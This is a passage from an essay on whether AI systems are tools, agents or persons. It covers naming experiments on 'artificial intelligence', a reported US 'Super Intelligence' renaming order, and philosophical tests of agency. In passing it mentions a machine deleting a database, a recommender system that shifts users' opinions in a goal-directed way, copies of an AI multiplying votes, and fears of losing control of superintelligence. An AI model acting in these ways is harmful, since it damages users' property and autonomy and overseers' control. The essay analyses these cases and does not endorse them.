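Bryson and her opponents argue about whether a machine is a person or a thing, while the philosopher David Gunkel thinks the division itself is the problem. According to Penguin Random House's summary of his 2023 book, *Person, Thing, Robot*, robots are artifacts and therefore things, but they also talk and interact with us in ways we associate with persons. Gunkel would rather replace the scheme than force robots into either category. Smith (2023), in a review also titled *Person, Thing, Robot*, adds that Gunkel isn't looking for a compromise either.

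Gunkel's objection is a problem for step 4, which seems plausible only if everything that isn't a person's equal must be a mere thing for people to use. Animals don't fit this, since most people rank a fox below a human, but a wild fox isn't anyone's tool. Still, a robot's owner needs to know whether she may switch it off, and she can't work that out just by rejecting both categories.

Bookbinder, in *Is AI a tool or are you?*, suggests that a tool must at least increase its user's agency, as a rake helps someone clear leaves from a yard. Morphine does this for a patient in pain after surgery, but stops doing it if the patient becomes addicted. Bookbinder thinks students who let ChatGPT do all their thinking are in a similar position to the addicted patient. On this account, a thing can stop being a tool without any change in its rank, since the patient's addiction doesn't raise the rank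 of the morphine.

### Insulting words for machines

Some people now use cold or insulting words for machines to remind everyone that machines are tools. The best known is "clanker", an insult for robots in *Star Wars* that people began applying to chatbots. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had used it to promote a bill that would let callers reach a human instead of a machine.

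In *Clanker*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) explains why he prefers the word "clanker" to "agent". He thinks "agent" suggests a delegate who can take the blame. If his coding tool submits a change to someone's project, he considers himself to have submitted it, and he thinks that if a machine deletes your database, the fault is yours. He also receives distressing emails from people whose long conversations with a chatbot seem to have fed their delusions, and he wants language that reminds people they are not talking to anyone.

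Others share some of these concerns. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) warns that treating AI as an increasingly independent agent hides the people behind it. Infactuous goes further than Ronacher in *What's wrong with slurs?*, arguing that slurs are wrong because of what they do to people, and that dehumanising non-humans is therefore "practically a public service".

Ronacher's essay drew criticism on a web forum, in the thread *clanker a word for the machine*. One commenter agreed with all of his arguments but saw no benefit in a derogatory word when "LLM" (large language model) would do. Another had turned down invitations to a group chat whose members bully AI agents for fun. This commenter was worried about people who had built something purely to simulate harassing humans, not about the agents' feelings. A third objected that "clanker" echoes a racist slur and suggested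 "bot" instead.

Ronacher concedes part of this last objection. He writes that some jokes about clankers reuse the imagery of slavery and segregation, and that he will find another word if that becomes the main association. Mille World's *clanker botlicker grok sucker and the politics of hating machines* objects that such insults also rank people, by treating those who use AI as less serious or capable than those who don't.

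The critics have the better case about the word "clanker". Ronacher wants to stop people from treating machines as persons, but insulting something normally means treating it as a person. The linguist Adam Aleksic, cited in Fritinancy's *Word of the week*, also sees a paradox in using "clanker" as a slur. "Program" distances people from the machine more because it expresses no feeling towards it. Ronacher's point about responsibility is sound, and he could make it just as well without the insult.

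Ronacher's essay is also a small piece of evidence against the idea that the name comes before the judgment. He had already decided that the machines were tools when he looked for a word to match. He calls them "AI" throughout without objecting to "artificial". He also allows that a future system might deserve moral consideration if it had lasting interests and could suffer, so he ranks today's machines low because of what he thinks they lack.

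### Origin, function and capacities

We could rank a thing by its origin, its purpose, or what it can do or feel. Origin is the weakest basis. A dishwasher and one of Čapek's artificial workers are both made in factories, yet even Bryson would object to owning the worker.

Function can justify some authority, but only within a role. A ship's pilot may order the look-out to watch for rocks, but not tell him whom to marry. Being created for a purpose also doesn't settle what a being with interests owes anyone. A couple may have a child because they want help on the farm, but the child is still free to leave and do other work.

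Capacities are the most plausible basis for moral worth, since it matters whether something can suffer. But they don't guarantee that humans will have the highest moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a being that gets a hundred times as much pleasure from a cookie as a human does. If all that matters is maximising pleasure, that being should get all the cookies. We could avoid this by giving equal status to everyone above some threshold of rationality. But then an AI could split into a million copies, collect a million cookies and cast a million votes before merging back into one.

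None of this settles who should be in charge. Bryson's work contains a better reason than ownership for keeping people in charge of machines. She points out that if your dog or your car kills a child, you are not guilty of murder, but you may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter. People who build and run a machine are likewise answerable for the harm it does, and they cannot prevent that harm unless they can direct or stop the machine. This reason applies whether the machine is a tool, like the car, or has purposes of its own, like the dog.

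## Experiments and surveys on what the name does

To test whether "artificial" lowers people's opinion of a machine, researchers can randomly assign each participant one name for it and compare the groups' ratings. The groups differ only in the name they read, so a difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the name.

### Ten names for one kind of system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the effects of different names for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. They had noticed that other researchers used many names for such software and rarely explained their choice. They gave each of 397 people one of ten names, with no description of the system or its purpose. Participants then rated statements such as "'the term' is controllable by humans" and "'the term' has intentions",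 with their assigned name in place of 'the term', from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

These are the average ratings for the properties that matter most here:

| Name | Controllable | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Robot | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Computer program | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Technical system | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.88 |
| Algorithm | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
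| Automated system | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Machine learning | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
| Decision support system | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.45 |

People considered "artificial intelligence" significantly less controllable than a "computer", a "robot" or a "computer program". They also considered it more human-like than the other nine terms, except "decision support system", where the difference was not statistically significant. They considered it more competent than five of the nine, including "algorithm" and "machine learning", and considered none of the nine significantly more competent.

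This is roughly the opposite of what the critics' argument predicts. Participants should have rated artificial intelligence less competent and less human-like than systems with plainer names if the name made them think of an inferior imitation, and more controllable if it made them think of a tool under human control. Companies seem to share the participants' impression. Langer and colleagues mention reports that many European firms advertise artificial intelligence in products that contain none, which they would have little reason to do if the name made products sound second-rate.

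People mostly disagreed that AI has a mind of its own, free will, beliefs, desires and emotions, giving it an average of 2.39 on the human-likeness scale, though they disagreed less firmly than they did about a computer. They thought on the whole that humans can control AI, since the average of 3.52 for controllability is still above the midpoint. That question was about whether people *can* control AI, whereas step 5 of the argument is that they *should*.

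Participants rated "robot" as more controllable than "artificial intelligence", and "computer" as more controllable still, so the history of forced labour behind the word "robot" may not explain its higher rating.

### Machines against humans on 13 tasks

The same participants then rated the thing they had been asked about on 13 tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). The tasks included predicting the weather, reading X-rays, evaluating job interviews and diagnosing mental illness.

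The name made no significant difference. After adjusting for how much each person liked technology, Langer and colleagues estimated that the other nine names scored between 0.14 points below "artificial intelligence" and 0.04 points above it. Given the margins of error, the true advantage of any of the nine is unlikely to exceed about 0.3 points. The task mattered about ten times as much as the name, with a gap of 1.8 points between the highest-rated task and the lowest. People thought machines were better than humans at predicting the weather and identifying faces, and much worse at diagnosing mental illness.

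Langer and colleagues suggest that asking people to compare a machine with a human may have hidden an effect of the name. People making that comparison may think of the machine only as "not a human", rather than as an algorithm or a robot in particular. They might have answered differently if asked only how well an algorithm reads X-rays.

That may be right, but it doesn't help the critics much. According to Step 3, the name places the machine below *humans*, so a comparison with humans is the right way to test for the effect. If people put every machine in the same "not a human" category whatever it is called, they are ranking it by what it is.

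A more serious problem is that the experiment didn't isolate the word "artificial". "Artificial intelligence" and "computer program" have no words in common, so a difference between them could come from either "artificial" or "intelligence". Perhaps "artificial" makes a machine sound a little worse, but "intelligence" has a larger effect in the other direction by making it sound clever and human-like. The experiment shows that the full name doesn't make machines seem worse than the other nine names do, but it can't show that "artificial" has no effect.

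### Who took part, and when

Langer and colleagues recruited adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments. All were native English speakers, 78% lived in the United Kingdom, and the average age was 35. The researchers acknowledge that the sample does not represent any country's population, and that the names may have different associations in other languages.

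The study was published in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Many participants would have known artificial intelligence mainly from films, news stories and recommendations on shopping sites. They gave "artificial intelligence" a familiarity score of 2.98, compared with 4.34 for "computer". More than a billion people now use AI, and those who have used a chatbot can draw on that experience as well as the name. A new study could easily find a different order among the terms.

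The effect of the name may well have shrunk since then. Langer and colleagues expected names to matter most when people know little else about a system, and less once they learn, for example, that it gets 95% of its predictions right. They gave participants no such information in their first experiment, so it probably shows the effect near its largest. But a smaller effect on today's users is a guess, and years of publicity may instead have given the phrase "artificial intelligence" stronger associations.

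The ratings are also only self-reports. Nobody in the experiment used a system, relied on its advice or tried to switch it off, so the results can't show whether a name changes how people treat a machine.

### The same decision from a manager and from a machine

People may dislike a decision because a machine made it, whatever the machine is called. An experiment can separate this from the effect of the name only if it varies the machine's name and also includes a human decision-maker for comparison.

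Langer and colleagues' second experiment used two workplace stories from a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a factory worker named Chris is assigned to check a particular machine part, based on data about which parts have worn out before. In the other, Chris works in a call centre and his performance is evaluated from the content and tone of recorded calls. Each of 622 people read one story, in which either "a manager" or a system with one of six names made the decision. They rated how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted it to be a good one, from 1 to 7.

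| Who or what decides | Call centre: fairness | Call centre: trust | Factory: fairness | Factory: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
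| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

In the call centre, people objected strongly to being judged by a machine. They rated the manager 2.8 points higher for fairness than artificial intelligence, a standardised difference of about 2.2 (the gap divided by the typical spread of individual answers). Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The standardised difference for trust was 1.9.

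"Artificial intelligence" also did worse than any other name in the call centre, which is the best evidence for the critics in either experiment. Calling the system a "sophisticated statistical model" instead raised its fairness score by about one point, a standardised difference of 0.7, and raised trust by slightly more. "Algorithm" also did better than "artificial intelligence" on both measures.

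But "computer program" scored almost as low as "artificial intelligence", and "computer program" doesn't suggest a fake program. So the low score probably has little to do with the imitation sense of "artificial". Perhaps "statistical model" suggests something dry and consistent, which is what people want from an evaluation, though the experiment didn't measure their reasons.

The best-liked machine name, "statistical model", still scored 1.75 points below the manager for fairness. Replacing "artificial intelligence" with any of the other machine names would have closed at most about a third of the gap with the manager, so most of the objection was to having a machine do the job.

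In the factory, however, people considered the assignment about as fair from a machine as from a manager under all six names. "Sophisticated statistical model" went from the best-liked machine in the call centre to the worst-liked in the factory, and "computer program" went from second-worst to best. If a name simply made people rank machines lower, it should do so in both places.

The smaller differences between names are somewhat uncertain. Fairness and trust were each measured with a single question. A third measure, which combined seven questions about whether the procedure was just, showed no effect of the name. Langer and colleagues compared "artificial intelligence" with five other machine names on all three measures, for a total of 15 comparisons for the call centre, and a couple of the significant results only just passed the usual threshold. The evidence for the advantage of "sophisticated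 statistical model" is much stronger.

Changing the name can also alter what researchers conclude from an otherwise identical study. Lee found no significant difference in trust between managers and algorithms for factory assignments. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they called the machine a "computer program" or a "robot", but they found one when they called it "artificial intelligence" or an "algorithm", the name Lee had used. They also point to an apparent conflict between two earlier findings. Lee found that people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while Marcinkowski and colleagues found in 2020 that people preferred "AI technology" to a human for university admissions. The names may explain part of the conflict, but so may the difference between a job and a university place. If the names do explain it, "AI" was the more popular label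 here, the opposite of the call centre result.

People can dislike machine decisions without being misled by a word, and they often have good reason to. For example, a manager who has worked with an employee for years may know that he sounded curt one day because a customer was shouting at him.

### Moral worth

Judgements of fairness and trust are about how well a decision is made and don't measure how much people think a machine's own interests count.

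The human-likeness ratings are more relevant to moral standing, because they include whether the thing can experience emotions and have desires. People who base moral worth on the capacity to suffer, and who doubt that AI has emotions, would rank it well below a human. Going by the same ratings, they would rank a "computer" lower still. This indirect evidence suggests that the name "artificial intelligence", if it has any effect, slightly raises a machine's moral standing compared with plainer names.

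Langer and colleagues also cite *Humans are perceived as better, but weaker, than artificial intelligence*, a 2021 comparison by Shank and colleagues of people's impressions of humans, AIs and computer systems working in teams. "Better" here describes an impression, not a considered view about whose interests count. Still, people can evidently look up to AI in one respect and down on it in another, much as Čapek's Domin did with his robots.

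A survey that uses only the name "AI" cannot show that the word lowers the moral rank people give a machine, because it has no other name for comparison. Low answers may also reflect a belief that present systems feel nothing, which is a belief about what those systems can do. To test whether people hold a machine's origin against it, researchers would have to describe a machine that really does suffer, as Schwitzgebel and Garza do in their thought experiments, and ask how much its suffering matters compared with a human's. They would then have to vary the name to test whether the word has any further effect.

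### "Super Intelligence" in the United States

In September 2026, the US government began to replace the word "artificial", and the President gave much the same reason as Worth had. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Keeping the old name was not an option, so the vote does not show whether people minded it.

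On 29 September, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He signed it after a summit with technology executives, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

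Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's reasoning that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Trump made the same point on 4 December when he said, "It's not artificial, it's super." The order's reasoning relies on the imitation sense of "artificial" and understates the Dartmouth group's ambitions.

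The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A modest program that predicts which parts will wear out can therefore legally count as Super Intelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, adds that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged.

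The order gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days to propose a new definition for legislation, including any change to the existing definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculates the deadline as 28 November.

Agencies have adopted the name unevenly. Giella reported on 6 December that a State Department page calls one programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but later uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. As Inside the Suits points out, the order sets no date for the switch, so an old page doesn't breach it.

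Outside the federal government, resistance has been more deliberate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for the few systems at or near superintelligence in the usual sense, an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Not all pollsters have switched either. On 21 November, YouGov asked Americans about "AI" in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026).

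### What the renaming could reveal

A government has renamed a technology by decree without changing its legal definition, which is close to what an experimenter would do. If the word "artificial" had been making people think less of machines, then people who get used to "Super Intelligence" should come to see them as more genuine, and perhaps as less suitable for use as tools.

The order doesn't fit that prediction. In it, the administration gave these systems a grander name but still described them as tools. It praised them for helping Americans achieve things and said they "amplify human ingenuity", and it kept a definition in which humans set the objectives. This is only weak evidence, because the order is two months old and was written to leave existing law alone, but it does show that one can drop the word "artificial" without dropping the idea of a tool.

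A grander name may also make people want more control. When he praised the new name, Trump also said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The industry already uses "superintelligence" for something people fear losing control of. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. People who have heard these warnings might well want someone to oversee a federal agency's mail-sorting system if it is called Super Intelligence.

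This makes it hard to compare public opinion before and after the order. The new name removes "artificial" and adds "super", so any change could come from either word. People may also answer differently because they think the question is about a different, more powerful kind of machine. Many will like or dislike the new name according to how they feel about Trump, who has called those who keep using the old one "the enemy". Meanwhile, the machines keep improving, which would change opinions under any name.

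Comparing Californians with other Americans wouldn't solve this. Californians read federal websites as well as state ones, and their politics differ from those of the country as a whole.

A pollster could avoid most of these problems by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "Super Intelligence" in the same week, with the legal definition printed above both questions. Comparing the halves separately among Trump's supporters and opponents would show how much of the effect was political. No such poll seems to have appeared in news coverage up to early December 2026, so the effect of the renaming on public opinion remains unknown.

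### Testing the word by itself

Even that poll could not separate the effect of dropping "artificial" from the effect of adding "super". A direct test of step 3 would keep "intelligence" and change only the word before it, giving three groups "artificial intelligence", "machine intelligence" and "synthetic intelligence" respectively. Langer and colleagues' ten names included only "artificial intelligence" from this set.

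All three groups should read the same description of the machine, including that engineers built it. Otherwise "artificial" might lower the ratings only because it makes the machine's origin clearer than "synthetic" does.

The questions should measure each kind of rank separately. Participants could say how well the machine would do a given task compared with a trained person, whether it is really intelligent, whose decision should stand if it and an experienced employee disagree, and whether mistreating it would matter for the machine's own sake. They should also say whether its owner may use it for any purpose and shut it down at will, because the critics think the ranking leads to that conclusion.

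If "artificial intelligence" scored lower than the other two names only on whether the machine is really intelligent, Worth would be right about how the word sounds. The argument would still fail at the next step, because people would not have drawn any conclusion about authority or moral worth. If the name also scored lower on authority and moral worth, and people were readier to treat the machine as a tool, the results would support the critics. If all three names scored about the same and well below a human, the cause of the low scores would be something about machines that a different adjective doesn't change.

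Familiarity could distort the result, because most people have heard "artificial intelligence" thousands of times and "synthetic intelligence" hardly ever. A second version could use a noun less often paired with "artificial", comparing an "artificial tutor", a "machine tutor" and a "synthetic tutor" that all teach the same lesson. An effect that appeared with "tutor" but not with "intelligence" would suggest that "artificial intelligence" has become just a name, as Simon predicted.

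The experiment would need more people per name than Langer and colleagues had. Their first experiment had about 40 per name, enough to reliably detect a standardised difference of about 0.6 between two names on a single rating. A difference of 0.3 would still be worth knowing about, but detecting it would take about 175 people per name, or 525 for three names. At the 67 pence each that they paid in their second experiment, the participants would cost about £350.

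## How to tell a tool from an agent

Defining a tool as a thing with no purposes of its own doesn't provide a way to test whether a particular machine has any. Step 4 of the argument, that whatever ranks below humans is properly a tool, depends on whether the machine has purposes, because it could rank below people in authority and moral worth and still have goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different results for the same machines.

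A thermostat turns a heater on when a room falls below 20°C and off when the room is warm enough. A chatbot answers one question about how to remove a wine stain, and the conversation ends. One morning, a coding agent receives a request to add a payment page to a company's website. It spends the day reading files, writing code, running tests and correcting its mistakes, and delivers the page that evening.

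### Beliefs and desires

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises a common view in philosophy, that an agent acts because of what it believes and wants. For example, someone reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes the cup contains some. Other philosophers think this is too strict, since people can act without first forming an intention, as when someone hears music and jumps up to dance. Others reserve the highest grade of agency for those who can examine their own desires. Unlike a dog, which eats when it is hungry, a person can ask why she eats when she is stressed and resolve to stop. Margaryan's standard, which requires an agent to reflect on its own conduct, is close to this last view.

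It is easy to describe even a thermostat in terms of beliefs and desires. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett says that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. He then discusses a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Describing them all as attempts to get food shows what they have in common, which a purely physiological description probably wouldn't. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so its wiring diagram already explains everything it does, and attributing a desire to it adds nothing to the explanation.

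The coding agent meets this condition much better than the chatbot. When a test fails, it may read the error message, search the documentation, rewrite a function or undo an earlier change. These actions have little in common except that they all help get the payment page working. The chatbot gives only one reply, so there is less behaviour to unify, although it would probably give much the same advice however the user worded the question.

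This makes it useful to describe the coding agent as having goals, but doesn't show that it has beliefs and desires like a person's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require these for agency, since a robot can navigate a room without having beliefs about it like ours. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also requires only "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

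### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether a machine really has beliefs. In *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), he asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its moves, and distinguished three approaches:

- **Physical stance:** predict from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. It won't reply, because it isn't plugged in.
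- **Design stance:** predict from knowledge of the program, assuming that it works as designed.
- **Intentional stance:** assume that the machine has goals, such as checkmate, and information about the board, and work out its most rational move.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. A human player's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent opponent. Dennett argued that it makes no difference whether we describe the computer as having beliefs or an "information-store", because we make the same predictions either way. The same person can use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

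The intentional stance works for the thermostat, but the rule "heat if below 20°C" predicts its behaviour just as well. The stance is far more useful for the chatbot. A user can guess roughly what it will answer by asking what a knowledgeable, helpful person would say, but nobody could work out the answer by hand from the billions of numbers inside the model. The coding agent's user can predict that there will be a payment page by evening without knowing which files the agent will change.

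These predictions fail when the machine isn't rational. A coding agent may call a function that doesn't exist, which no sensible programmer with the documentation open would do. To anticipate such mistakes, the user has to go back to the design stance and know something about how language models work.

Dennett wrote that we can treat computers as intentional systems regardless of what they are made of or where they came from. He called a chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because it could only play chess, not because people had made it.

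### Agents that maintain themselves

On Dennett's account, whether something is an intentional system depends on who is trying to predict it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), wanted a definition that would hold even if nobody was watching. They set three conditions:

1. **Individuality:** the system separates itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by building and repairing its own membrane.
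2. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system actively changes how it interacts with its surroundings.
3. **Normativity:** the system acts according to a norm that it generates itself, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors serve no norm of hers, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits by its own standard, since it needs to stay warm, but the mother is the one acting.

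The second condition was the hardest to define. Someone who dives off a cliff brings about her own fall, unlike someone who falls off it by accident, but the two move in much the same way, so the condition can't depend only on the movement. It also can't require the agent to supply the energy, because a gliding bird gets its energy from the wind and is still acting. In simplified form, Barandiaran and colleagues describe a system in state S and an environment in state E with two equations, dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), in which each affects the other. They add a third, Δp = H(S), for moments when the system changes p, one of the conditions that govern the interaction, as the diver does when she pushes off from the rock.

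None of the three machines is an agent by this standard. The room's occupant set the thermostat to 20°C, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room stays cold. If the payment page doesn't work, the company loses sales but the coding agent runs as before. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually count as "agents" only because their parts are fixed together and their designers judge how well they perform.

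But their conditions don't require a system to be alive. A program that had to earn the money for its own server, and stopped running if it failed, would come closer to meeting them. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still traces agency back to self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells.

This definition supports the view that today's AI systems are not agents, but it may be the wrong one for deciding how dangerous a machine is. A homing missile doesn't maintain itself, and it destroys itself when it hits its target, but anyone trying to avoid it still needs to know that it will change course to follow them.

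### Comparing a device with a goal-seeker

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compared two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An "agent" has a goal and usually chooses whichever action best achieves it. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

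P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

For example, if the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device before the behaviour was observed, and the behaviour is three times as likely from an agent as from a device, the probability that the system is an agent is now 75%.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could react only to what was in front of it and to its last move, which still allowed about 280 trillion different rules. As an agent, it could have the goal of reaching any one of the balloons. Both explanations allowed for occasional mistakes. Their results imply these approximate odds:

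| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then went to a different one. The device explanation fit better when Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent never changes its goal, but the agent explanation fit far better when they allowed for changes of goal. The result therefore depends on what kinds of agent the observer has thought of.

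Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Their other example is the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network only reacted to the current position, but describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while describing its goal of winning at Go takes a few words.

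By the same reasoning, the chatbot could count as an agent even though it only turns a question into an answer. But a single answer is little evidence, since a tendency to produce the sort of text that usually follows such a question may explain it as well as a goal of helping the user. The coding agent provides more evidence because it takes hundreds of steps, including recoveries from its own mistakes, that would be hard to explain without mentioning the payment page.

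### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out a weakness in comparing explanations of observed behaviour. If a rock is the right size to block a pipe, an observer who looks only at what it does might conclude that its goal is to stop the water. But the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A shop that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, since it would charge less if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

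The paper illustrates the test with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30%.

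The experimenter can now move the cheese or change the ice, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should try to go left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip 75% of the time, it should also try to go left, because it will usually end up on the right. A mouse that had only learned to walk towards cheese would get the second case wrong.

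The method can also distinguish a goal from a means. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the finished system usually doesn't, because its policy no longer changes.

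How this applies to language models is less clear, because they can respond to new information without further training. If a user asks a chatbot whether to turn left or right for the station, and adds that they always do the opposite of what they're told, a chatbot that deliberately names the wrong direction has adapted its answer to the effect the answer will have. The question about the wine stain gives the chatbot no such information. The coding agent, by contrast, sees the effects of its actions as it works. If the command that normally runs the tests starts deleting them, a competent coding agent will notice and stop using it.

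The test can also reveal goals that designers didn't intend. Some researchers had proposed making content recommendation safer by rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. They argued that the system would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on how developers build the model. If they use data on past users' behavior, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system recommends. By this test, the system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way.

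### An illustration with numbers

In a hypothetical example, a machine chooses between turning left and turning right, and there is a reward on the left. It could be a fixed device that turns left 90% of the time, or a goal-seeker that turns towards the reward 90% of the time. Moving the reward to the right would help distinguish the two, because only the goal-seeker would then usually turn right.

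The machine turns left eight times out of eight. Under both hypotheses, each left turn has a probability of 0.9, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The eight turns therefore don't favor either hypothesis, and neither would eight hundred more.

The experimenter then moves the reward to the right and lets the machine see it. The machine turns right four times out of four. Each of these turns had a probability of 0.9 under the goal-seeker hypothesis and 0.1 under the device hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.1)⁴, or 6,561 to 1 in favour of the goal-seeker.

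Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be more than 99.9% sure that the goal-seeker is the better one. Someone who began by thinking the device 1,000 times as likely as the goal-seeker should now favour the goal-seeker by about 6.6 to 1. But if the machine hadn't been able to find out that the reward had moved, a goal-seeker would also have kept turning left, and the four turns would have been no evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

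The result rules out only the device that the experimenter considered. A simple machine that steers towards whatever is brightest would also have turned right if the reward was a lamp. To test for that, the experimenter could reverse the steering, so that a command to turn right moves the machine left, and give it time to learn. A light-follower would keep steering towards the lamp and so move away from it, while a goal-seeker that can learn would start steering the other way.

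### The observer's choice of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency first requires making some choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They use a four-part version of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency and argue that each condition depends on such a choice.

- **Boundary:** when someone feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
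- **Source of action:** whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in our model of causes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test.
- **Goal:** we can describe any behaviour as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C might have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. We need a further principle to exclude goals like these.
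- **Adaptation:** a system that always gives the same output for the same input is fixed in one sense, but in another sense it adapts whenever its input changes.

When a coding agent stops using a faulty command, we can say that it has adapted, or that it has been following one fixed rule all along for turning text into actions. But if following a fixed rule ruled out agency, a person whose brain followed a fixed rule for turning experience into action wouldn't be an agent either.

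Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the number of agents depends on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning systems, one part, the critic, estimates how good each action is, and another part, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one.

Barandiaran and colleagues would disagree about the boundary. They argue that if every agent needs an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, and the observer is also an agent, then the observer needs another observer, and so on forever. Some agents must therefore draw their own boundaries, as cells do. This is a good reason to think that a cell's boundary doesn't exist only for observers. It is a weaker objection to Abel and colleagues' claim, which is about measuring agency, because a biologist still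 has to decide whether to study the cell or the whole animal.

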